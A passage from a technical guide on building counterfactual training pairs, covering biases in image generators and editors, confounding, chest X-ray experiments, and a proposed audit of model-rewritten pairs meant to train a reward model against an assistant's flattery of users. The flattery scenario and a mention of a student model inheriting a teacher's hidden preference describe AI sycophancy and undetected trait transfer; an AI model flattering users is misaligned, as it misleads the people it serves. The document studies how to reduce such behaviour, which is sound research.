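Generated sets have biases of their own. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) shows images from Howard and colleagues' dataset in which the word "tattoo" produced a shirtless man and "old" produced a black-and-white photograph. A student model could learn to associate old people with black-and-white photographs.

To prevent such changes, they repainted only people's visible skin. One model finds the people in a photograph, another finds the skin, and the mask is where the two overlap. A third model, BrushNet, fills the mask using a prompt as short as "A photo of a woman". They then used a word list to change the caption where necessary, for example from "actress" to "actor". The researchers made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 photographs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, which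 gave 1,212,082 edited images.

They compared the results with other generated images using several measures of realism. FID is the distance between the statistics of a set of generated images and those of real photographs, so lower is better. The aesthetic score comes from a model trained on people's ratings.

| Images | FID | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 3.76 |
| Repainted skin | 17.0 | 3.61 |
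| Stable Diffusion, from the same captions | 32.6 | 3.79 |
| Le and colleagues | 39.3 | 3.69 |
| Howard and colleagues | 54.9 | 4.49 |

The aesthetic score can't be measuring realism, since two generated sets score higher than real photographs. The FID result is more reasonable but favours repainting, because most of each repainted image is an untouched photograph from the comparison collection, while the last two datasets also show different subjects. On another distance measure, CMMD, plain Stable Diffusion images did better than the repainted ones (0.25 against 0.36).

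A test of how well the images measure bias is more informative. On real photographs, a CLIP model recognised 78.4% of the men and 92.8% of the women, a gap of 14.4 points. The gap was 5.0 points on repainted photographs and 0.5 on Howard and colleagues' images, where the model recognised more than 99% of both men and women. Those images had passed a filter that required CLIP to detect the attributes, so they were bound to be easy for a CLIP model. Repainting did better but still understated the gap by about two thirds.

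Bias can remain inside the mask. Sirotkin and colleagues note that BrushNet may add makeup to women and beards to men. It also gives everyone in a group photograph the same gender, and it occasionally adds a camera for no apparent reason. When a man is repainted as a woman, the suit and haircut outside the mask stay the same. Whether that is right depends on what the pair is for, as it did with "congress" and "parliament" when the target was British English.

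### Pairs built from a model's mistakes

Le and colleagues changed nouns without checking which ones CLIP confused. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the student's mistakes. In one case, a search for someone playing chess alone returned a photograph of several players. An editor removed the extra players, and the student learned to match the query with the edited image rather than the original. The method also corrects wrong captions that the student retrieves for an image.

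Before editing, Gemini 2.5 Flash checks that the retrieved image is actually wrong, because the dataset doesn't list every acceptable answer. It then writes the editing instruction. For photographs, the image editor Flux2-9B makes three versions, and the program keeps the one closest to the original. In training, the student model gets groups of three images and three captions, in which each image fits only one caption. Recognizing the editor's style therefore does little to help the student match them, because an edited image is the right answer for one caption and the wrong answer for the other two.

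On a test of finding photographs from captions, the student's first result was correct 44.2% of the time before the edits were added and 46.1% with 107,000 edits. With 145,000 pairs made by Le and colleagues' method, the figure was 44.6%. It was 43.7% when examples were chosen without regard to the student's mistakes, and 44.2% when the wrongly retrieved items were used without editing, so the improvement depends on both the mistakes and the corrections.

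The quality of the image editor also mattered. The student scored 43.9% with pairs from InstructPix2Pix, an editor from 2023, which was slightly worse than with no pairs. It scored 46.4% with pairs from a newer Gemini image model. People checked 800 of the edits made with the standard editors and accepted 95.5% of the caption pairs and 89.5% of the image pairs. In 21 of the 400 image edits, the editor redrew the scene instead of the relevant detail, an error that appeared in none of the caption edits.

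*SafetyPairs* (2025) uses counterfactual image generation to try to isolate the features that make an image unsafe. A hypothetical pair might show the same child in the same kitchen, holding a knife in one image and a spoon in the other. If the generator also darkened the kitchen whenever it added a knife, a safety classifier could learn to flag dark kitchens.

### When the generator has learned the same correlation

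Suppose that most nurses in a generator's training images were women in scrubs, and most men in hospitals were older doctors in white coats. When asked to turn a female nurse into a male one, the generator may also make him older and put him in a white coat. The pair then repeats the link between gender and these features that it was meant to break.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, treat this problem formally. A confounder is a common cause that makes two features go together, such as the way someone collected the photographs. To measure its effect, the researchers compare how feature A is distributed when B is merely observed with how it would be distributed if someone set B. When neither feature causes the other, their measure simplifies to

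confounding(A; B) = 2 · I(A; B),

where I is the mutual information. If a generator can set one feature while leaving the other alone, the confounding in its images is zero, and it doesn't matter which of the two it sets. Cutting and pasting patches of existing images does not help, because each patch keeps the old combination.

One of their experiments used celebrity photographs from CelebA and a student that predicts hair colour. They chose the training set so that blond hair went with being a woman:

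| | Not blond | Blond |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Women | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The formula gives a confounding of 0.21 bits. If a perfect editor added a copy of every photograph with the hair colour switched, the data would contain 80,000 men and 30,000 women with each colour, and the confounding would be zero.

Now suppose the editor has learned the correlation too. When it makes a man blond, it sometimes also makes him look like a woman, and when it makes a blond woman dark-haired, it sometimes also makes her look like a man. If this happens in 20% of such edits, the confounding in the combined data is 0.04 bits, still far below the original 0.21. At 50%, it is back to 0.21. These rates are invented, and the calculation is not in the paper. A biased editor can therefore still reduce the confounding, as long as it usually keeps the other feature fixed.

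In the experiment, pairs from a diffusion model raised the student's accuracy from 91.2% to 94.7%. The researchers had trained the diffusion model only on the part of the data without the spurious correlation. Repeating the photographs from that part in the training data, without using a generator, gave 92.6%. On images of digits whose colours went with the digit 95% of the time, the diffusion model raised accuracy from 50.1% to 73.8%, but an older type of generator lowered it to 41.0%.

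### Chest X-rays from a biased generator

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, trained their generators on the biased data itself. The student's task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The researchers sampled the training data so that illness correlated with sex. At a bias of 0.95, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women were ill, while at 0.5, sex and illness were unrelated.

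They compared three kinds of generator, which differ in what else may change when the illness does:

- A fixed generator changes only the illness.
- An associative generator also changes anything that is correlated with the illness, including age.
- A causal generator changes only what the illness affects, such as lung volume.

A generator made one new image for each X-ray in the training set, reversing the proportions of healthy and ill patients for each sex. The student trained on both the real and generated images and was tested on data with no added bias. The table shows AUROC in per cent for students trained with counterfactuals of real X-rays. For the lower half of the table, only 10% of the data had labels.

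| Labelled data | Bias | No generated images | Fixed | Associative | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
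| 10% | 0.95 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 79.7 |

Across all settings, the average was 78.9 without generated images and 79.8, 81.5 and 81.7 with the three kinds of counterfactual. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that generated images helped at every level of bias. The averages support this, although a few individual results were slightly worse than the baseline. New images not based on particular X-rays did slightly better on average (80.7 to 82.3).

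With full labels, a bias of 0.95 lowered the student's performance by 9.6 points, and the causal counterfactuals recovered 2.5 of them. With few labels, generated images helped even when there was no bias, so part of that gain probably comes from having more training data. The researchers did not test whether repeating the X-rays that went against the bias, those of ill men and healthy women, would have worked as well.

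The generators could help because sex and illness were separate inputs, and even at a bias of 0.95 the training data included some ill men and healthy women. At a bias of 1 it included none, and the student did hardly better than guessing, scoring 50.3 without generated images and 52.7 with causal counterfactuals. The result should hold when a team knows the spurious feature, has labels for it, and has some examples that break the correlation. It gives little reason to expect the method to work for features that nobody has labelled.

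An image generator can change features that the team isn't rebalancing, such as age. Pleural effusion is more common in older patients, and when the associative generator added or removed it, the patient's apparent age shifted by an average of 9.7 years, compared with 3.5 for the fixed generator and 3.8 for the causal one. Overall accuracy barely fell. But on X-rays from another hospital collection, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points without generated images. Associative counterfactuals reduced it only to 7.7, compared with 6.2 for fixed ones and 6.7 for causal ones.

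The causal generator depends on a correct graph of causes and effects. In an experiment with coloured digits, the researchers deliberately reversed the graph's arrows, and the generator then did as badly as the worse alternative in each case.

### What reaches the student

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite theoretical and experimental work showing that models trained on generated data can inherit or amplify its biases. Sirotkin and colleagues give a direct example with repainted photographs. They trained a CLIP model further on different mixtures and measured how often it recognised men and women. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test.

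| Further training | Men recognised | Women recognised | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.4% | 70.2% |
| Real men, plus the same photographs repainted as women | 96.9% | 96.8% | 69.2% |
| Real women, plus the same photographs repainted as men | 81.1% | 100% | 69.1% |
| Repainted only, gender changed | 29.5% | 98.3% | 67.7% |
| Repainted only, gender kept | 95.7% | 99.1% | 68.5% |

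The last two rows use the same generator, so poor image generation can't explain why recognition of men collapsed in only one of them. In the images where the gender was changed, every "man" had the clothes and surroundings from a photograph of a woman, and every "woman" had those from a photograph of a man. The researchers suggest that CLIP recognises gender mainly from clothing and context, which in this mixture always indicated the wrong gender. It is unclear why this affected men so much more than women.

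The second row is the best result. Recognition rates were already balanced, but before training the model chose "a person" over "a man" for 73% of the photographs of men and "a person" over "a woman" for only 5% of those of women. After training, the figures were 99% and 98%. Training on a larger mixture of all the real and repainted photographs gave only 3% and 7%, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 63.3%.

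### Removing an object from the generator

A team could also try to make pairs by giving the generator the same prompt before and after removing a concept from it. Concept erasure edits a diffusion model's weights so that it no longer draws, say, couches. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods on Stable Diffusion. Their prompts named two objects and gave an attribute to the first, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". They erased the first object and checked whether the second had taken on its attribute.

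Before erasure, CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of the images, so the generator already made this mistake often. After erasure, the figure was 52% to 61%, depending on the method. Checks with three other models gave similar results. In one example, erasing "bench" from a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The attention map for "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

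The prompt still describes something wooden, and with the bench gone, the bird may be the only object left that the description could apply to. Saha and colleagues did not train a student on these images. But in a pair made this way, the bench would disappear and the bird would turn to wood in the same edit, so a student would have no way to learn which change the label referred to.

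## How to audit a set of pairs before training

Some errors, such as a wooden bird, are easy to spot in a single image. But most of the errors described so far show up only across many pairs, so a team has to measure them before it trains on the set.

Suppose a team wants its assistant to flatter users less. The team collects 5,000 of the assistant's flattering answers and uses a language model to remove the flattery from each. It plans to train a reward model on the resulting pairs, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. All figures in this example are invented.

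Researchers already use most of the tests below, though usually only one or two at a time. The order of the tests, their adaptation to flattery and the choice of repairs are proposals. The team should also decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) similarly committed in advance to analyzing three sets of its paired prompts: all the pairs, those rated at least 4, and those rated 5.

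### Reading a random sample blind

The team draws 300 pairs at random. Two readers see the answers one at a time, in shuffled order, and mark each as flattering or not without knowing which ones the rewriter wrote. They then see the two answers in each pair side by side and judge what else changed. Sen and colleagues also worked blind when they checked model-written edits of sexist and hateful posts, with two of them labelling each edit without looking at the original.

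A pair is bad if the rewrite still flatters the user. If 12 of the 300 are bad, the estimated rate is 4%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ).

With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, or 115 to 343 of the 5,000 pairs. Halving its width would require reading about four times as many pairs. If the readers found no bad pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3/n).

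Published checks are often smaller. In *UNMASK* (2026), one reviewer read 100 edits that a model had accepted. The edits were supposed to remove a spurious feature without changing the label. The reviewer found that 98 removed the feature and 94 kept the label. By the same formula, the share of accepted edits that changed the label could be from about 3% to 12%.

The readers should answer separate questions about whether the edit worked, whether the result is plausible and whether anything else changed. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators checked edits meant to make a paper's reasoning unsound and found that 90.2% did so and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal. It also helps to tell readers which unwanted changes to look for. Auditors in the paired-prompt study were told to lower a pair's rating if, for example, one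 prompt asks for a single item and the other for a list, or one is for a child and the other for a graduate student.

The team can find more bad pairs by reading extra ones where two automatic checkers disagree. Suppose they disagree on 500 of the 5,000 pairs. The random sample then has about 270 pairs from the agreed group, 6 of them bad, and 30 from the disputed group, also with 6 bad. The readers go through another 120 disputed pairs, which brings the total there to 36 bad pairs in 150. Simply pooling everything they read would give 42 bad pairs in 420, or 10%, which is far too high because disputed pairs are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its real size gives

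0.9 × 6/270 + 0.1 × 36/150 = 4.4%.

Another way to choose extra pairs is to look for examples whose text makes a trained classifier less confident of the assigned label than it would be with no text. Sen and colleagues found that such examples were often mislabelled. In one, the rewriter had changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is just as sexist.

Human readers also make mistakes. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang et al.) reports agreement between annotators of κ = 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement can be lower when people have to say which of two answers is better. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026), two authors compared 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness (κ = 0.58) but only 60% for summaries (κ = 0.21). Readers checking for flattery should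 therefore decide whether an answer flatters the user, not whether it is better, and practise on a small batch first.

This test is poor at finding flattery by omission. If a user shares a weak poem and the answer mentions none of its faults, the answer may look neutral to someone who reads nothing else.

### Measuring what else changed

Next, the team measures other attributes of the originals and the rewrites. A program can count words and lists in all 5,000 pairs, while the readers rate tone and correctness in the sample of 300.

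| Attribute | Originals | Rewrites | Preferred answers identified from this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user (the target) | 100% | 4% | 98% |
| Median length | 212 words | 188 words | 91% |
| Warm or encouraging tone | 70% | 25% | 72.5% |
| Contains a list | 31% | 30% | 50.5% |
| Factually correct | 88% | 85% | 51.5% |

The last column uses Curci and colleagues' formula, except for length, where it is the share of pairs in which the rewrite is shorter.

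Some shortening is unavoidable, because the rewriter deletes sentences of praise. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get 91% of these pairs right. The change in tone may be worse. Unless the team also wants a colder assistant, many of the pairs train the wrong behavior.

The figures for correctness show only the net change, so the errors the rewriter corrected offset some of those it introduced. If it introduced an error in 15 of the 300 sampled pairs and corrected an error in 6 others, accuracy would fall by only 3 points, but about 250 pairs in the full set would train the reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

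A paraphrase can show whether a change is a general habit of the rewriter or a result of removing flattery. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline to test whether a model responds to a particular edit or to any rewording, and adjusts for the length of the edit. On DiscrimEval, a test of decisions about people, no demographic difference remained after comparison with the baseline, although some had looked large. A gender bias did remain on a set of professional biographies.

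Applying this to training pairs is a proposal. The team would have the rewriter paraphrase the flattering answers, keeping the flattery and changing about as many words as it did when removing it. If the paraphrases are also shorter than the originals, the rewriter probably shortens most texts, and rewriting both members of each pair should help. If answers turn colder only when the rewriter removes flattery, rewriting both members will leave the difference in warmth in place.

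The table covers only attributes that someone thought to list. To look for others, the team can use a tool that compares two collections of texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. The tool counts how many texts in each collection activate each feature, and a language model then describes the largest differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that prompting a language model to name the differences can work about as well.

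Either method can turn up differences that are due only to chance. The team should look for candidate differences in half the pairs and test them on the other half. If it tests 40 candidates at the usual 5% significance level, about two will pass even if none is real.

Auditors can also use an independent reward model to choose which pairs to read. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one to score the chosen and rejected answers in several public preference datasets. If the original answer scores much higher than the rewrite, the rewriter may have removed something useful, or the reward model may give flattery high scores. Auditors therefore shouldn't use the score to decide whether a pair stays in the set.

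### Telling originals from rewrites

The third test is to train a classifier to tell originals from revisions. When Kaushik and colleagues did this with their human-edited film reviews, BERT was 77.3% accurate, against 50% for guessing, and two simpler classifiers scored 67.4% and 69.2%. On their shorter inference examples, no classifier did much better than always answering "revised", which was right 66.7% of the time.

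Human editors also leave traces, but theirs appeared under both labels. In the flattery set, the rewriter wrote every preferred answer, so a reward model could use any trace of the rewriter to identify the preferred answer.

Every original flatters the user and almost no rewrite does, so a classifier could tell them apart with nearly 100% accuracy by detecting flattery, which would reveal nothing about style. The team should instead compare the rewrites with the assistant's own unflattering answers. It can get these by sampling more answers to the same prompts and dropping the prompts for which the assistant always flatters. All answers to a prompt should go in the same half of the data, training or test, because otherwise the classifier could use the topic to guess which answers are rewrites.

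Suppose the classifier correctly labels 81% of 1,000 held-out answers, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. As a control, the team randomly splits the assistant's own unflattering answers into two groups and confirms that the classifier can't tell them apart. The pairs then fail the audit, because something other than obvious flattery distinguishes the preferred answers.

The result doesn't identify the cue or show that a reward model would use it. A score near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier is strong enough to detect a cue. The best classifier to use is the model the team plans to train, since it is the one that might learn the cue.

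### Predicting the preference without the prompt

A classifier given the answers but not the prompt can find a different kind of shortcut. Researchers have long used this test on inference data by hiding the premise. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) applied it to model-written data in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's human writers received. BERT identified the label from the hypothesis alone 86% to 96% of the time in the model-written sets, compared with 72% in the human-written one.

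The models reused the same words. "Swimming" appeared 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, with the label "contradiction" 92% of the time. A simple classifier that used only ten words was right more than 60% of the time on each model-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

Reading a sample would not have revealed the problem. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each set by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The models in their study wrote new hypotheses instead of editing existing ones, so minimal edits should contain fewer of these giveaways.

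High accuracy without the prompt isn't always a fault in the flattery set. "What a brilliant question!" is flattery after almost any question, so a reward model can learn to recognize it from the response alone. The model does need the prompt to judge "You're right," which is flattery only if the user is wrong.

Suppose that in 350 of the pairs the user makes a false claim, which the original response endorses and the rewrite corrects. A classifier that never sees the prompt picks the preferred response 96% of the time by choosing whichever one disagrees. A reward model could learn the same rule and penalise the assistant for agreeing with users who are right.

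Adding 350 pairs in which the user is right and the preferred answer agrees fixes this. Disagreement is then correct in only half of the pairs, and the classifier's accuracy should fall towards 50%. In the inference pairs of Kaushik and colleagues, the same hypothesis similarly appears under different labels because the premise changes.

This test can't find shortcuts that depend on the prompt. For example, if the rewriter added a safety warning only to answers about medicine, a classifier might need to see the question to make full use of the warning.

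### Looking for leftover flattery

A rewriter can delete the praise but keep the judgement that led to it. In the weak poem example, the original calls the poem stunning and mentions no faults. The rewrite drops "stunning" but still mentions no faults.

To check whether the rewrites retain traces of the flattering originals, the team runs the assistant's unflattering answers through the same rewriter with the same instruction. It then trains a classifier, called the attacker, to tell from the rewrites alone which ones came from flattering originals.

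He et al. provide a good example to follow for this test, although they worked with image embeddings. They used separate data to fit the erasure method, train the attacker and test it. They also shuffled the labels to see how well an attacker could score by luck. On the hospital X-rays, they counted only scores above 0.578 as evidence of leakage. For text, the attacker should be a fine-tuned language model rather than a linear classifier.

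The attacker should also know attributes that go with flattery, because leakage can be visible only among examples that share them. Suppose the assistant flatters people more when they share their own work:

| Topic | Rewrites of flattering answers | Rewrites of unflattering answers | Attacker's AUROC within the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own work | 320 | 80 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions | 120 | 480 | 0.52 |

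He and colleagues average such scores, weighting each group by its number of comparisons, here 320 × 80 and 120 × 480. The average is 0.59, which hides a serious problem with answers about people's own work. Because averages can hide such problems, they recommend reporting the score for each group. A single score calculated over the whole set could also hide the problem, as with the chest tubes.

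A low score shows only that this attacker found little. The test also doesn't show whether the leftovers would affect a reward model.

### Counting the kinds of edit

The rewriter may also use mostly one kind of flattery. Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common kinds of edit in their film reviews. In *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), three annotators rated the plausibility of 534 model-written counterfactual captions and recorded the type of edit and any explicit negation in each.

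The categories should come from real conversations, not the pairs, because otherwise the table would have no row for a kind of flattery that the rewriter never edits. The last column comes from a sample of the assistant's everyday conversations.

| Change made by the rewriter | Pairs | Share of pairs | Share of flattery in real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes praise of the user or the question | 3,900 | 78% | 45% |
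| Tones down praise of the user's work | 700 | 14% | 25% |
| Corrects a false claim that the original endorsed | 350 | 7% | 20% |
| Adds criticism that the original left out | 50 | 1% | 10% |

Diversity can be summarised as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each kind of edit. By this measure, the pairs are about as varied as a set with 1.6 equally common kinds, and the conversations are about as varied as one with 3.2. The kinds underrepresented in the pairs are those that require the rewriter to know whether the user is right or the work is good.

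A random sample of 300 pairs would include only about three of the rarest kind, so the team should have a model sort all 5,000 pairs by category and then have people check at least 50 from each. Counting the pairs in each category doesn't measure how well the rewriter made each edit, and it can't reveal a kind of flattery that is missing from the list of categories.

### Comparing students trained on different writers

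In the last test, the team trains small reward models on pairs from different writers. It starts with 1,000 flattering answers that have the mix of flattery found in real conversations. Writer A (which produced the 5,000 pairs), writer B (a model from another company) and a group of people each edit all 1,000 answers. Every reward model is trained with the same originals, number of pairs and settings.

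A second group of people writes the test pairs, 300 of each kind, so that students trained on human-written pairs don't score better just because the same editors wrote the test. The team finalizes these pairs before training and never trains on them. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* did the same with its test sets. Two people wrote 200 of its test captions, and a reviewer replaced 10 that broke the instructions.

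The test set should include one kind of pair that appears in none of the training sets. Here, that kind is deserved agreement, where the user is right and the better answer says so. The table shows how often each student prefers the better answer.

| Training pairs | Praise removed | False claim corrected | Criticism added | Deserved agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 55% | 88% |
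| Writer A | 93% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Writer B | 92% | 77% | 70% | 85% |
| People | 91% | 79% | 74% | 87% |

Writer A's student does no better on missing criticism than a student trained without pairs, which suggests that writer A rarely adds criticism. On deserved agreement, writer A's student does 27 points worse than the one trained without pairs. Perhaps writer A deletes every expression of agreement when it corrects a false claim, even where the user was partly right, and so taught its student a new error.

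Only this test measures whether the student picks up the writer's errors, because it changes the writer, keeps the rest of the training the same and looks for a change in the student's errors. The other six tests examine only the pairs, so they can show that an error is there to be learned but not that a student learns it. The models Kaushik and colleagues trained mostly did better on reviews from other sources, even though BERT could often recognise the revisions. A student can also pick up a trait that checks on the data miss. In one set of experiments, a student model picked up its teacher's preference for dolphins from paraphrases that two judges had approved.

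The 24-point gap between writers A and B on deserved agreement has a margin of error of about 7 points from the choice of test pairs. Retraining the same student adds variation, so the team should repeat each run several times. Sen and colleagues used five runs.

They also found that some writers can't edit every example. Of 1,244 sexist posts, ChatGPT produced an edit for 1,242 and Polyjuice for only 691. They let each writer's set contain different originals, because a team in practice would use whatever a writer could produce. To isolate the effect of the writing, it is better to use only the originals that every writer edited and to report the failures separately.

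The student's base model can also affect the result. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models lean slightly towards answers from the model they were built on. If writer B and the student share a base model, this could distort the comparison, so the team should repeat it with a student built on another model.

The test takes 40 short training runs, five for each combination of two base models and four training conditions. People also have to write 2,200 pairs, which takes about 183 hours at the five minutes per edit that Kaushik and colleagues recorded. A team with less money could train on 300 human edits and test on 100 pairs of each kind, but it would detect only large differences.

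The audit would still miss some errors. If both models and the human editors overlook the same kind of flattery, the students trained on their pairs will look equally good. A small student trained on 1,000 pairs may also behave differently from a large one trained on 5,000.

### Choosing a repair

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30, counting only the annotators' pay. A model-written example cost them about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, using open models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The dollar figures in the table use these estimates. Larger models would cost more, as would paying people to edit a long answer instead of choosing between two.

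| Failure | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many disputed pairs still contain flattery | Discard the 500 disputed pairs | Loses about 380 good pairs and leaves about 100 bad ones |
| A classifier recognises the rewriter's general style | Rewrite both sides of each pair | About $50 for another 5,000 rewrites; neither answer is then in the assistant's own words |
| Length or warmth identifies the preferred answer | Add neutral pairs that vary only that feature | Someone has to name the feature and confirm that people see a tie |
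| A classifier picks the preferred answer without the prompt | Add pairs with the opposite preference | 350 new prompts in which the user is right, with the facts checked |
| Flattery can be recovered, or one writer's student has errors that others lack | Change the writer | About $50 for 5,000 new pairs, plus the time to repeat the audit |
| Students of every model writer fail on the same kind of edit | Commission human edits of that kind | About $650 for 500 pairs |

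Discarding pairs is the easiest repair, but it can make another problem worse. If 40 of the 50 pairs that add missing criticism are disputed, discarding the disputed pairs would leave the reward model with only 10 examples of that kind. The team should count the pairs of each kind of edit again after every repair.

Using a different model to write the pairs replaces one set of habits with another, and using several models may not help much. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how strongly models favour their own summaries. Training on text from several models reduced this preference only slightly more than training on text from one, and training on human text reduced it most.

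Model-written data can do as well as human data for the same money. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on ordinary preference data, not counterfactual pairs, and had a language model judge the results. At every budget up to $1,000, model-written data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, one human dataset beat the best model-written result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but human data never caught up on summaries.

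Dividing $13,000 between human and model-written data rarely helped, and the average result never clearly beat the better source used alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for model-written data alone. But Sen and colleagues, who did use counterfactual pairs, got their best results on sexism from a mixture of human and model edits.

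The two studies differ in too many ways to show when mixing works. In the flattery set, the human budget is better spent on the 1% of pairs that add missing criticism than on more pairs that delete praise, which every writer already does well.
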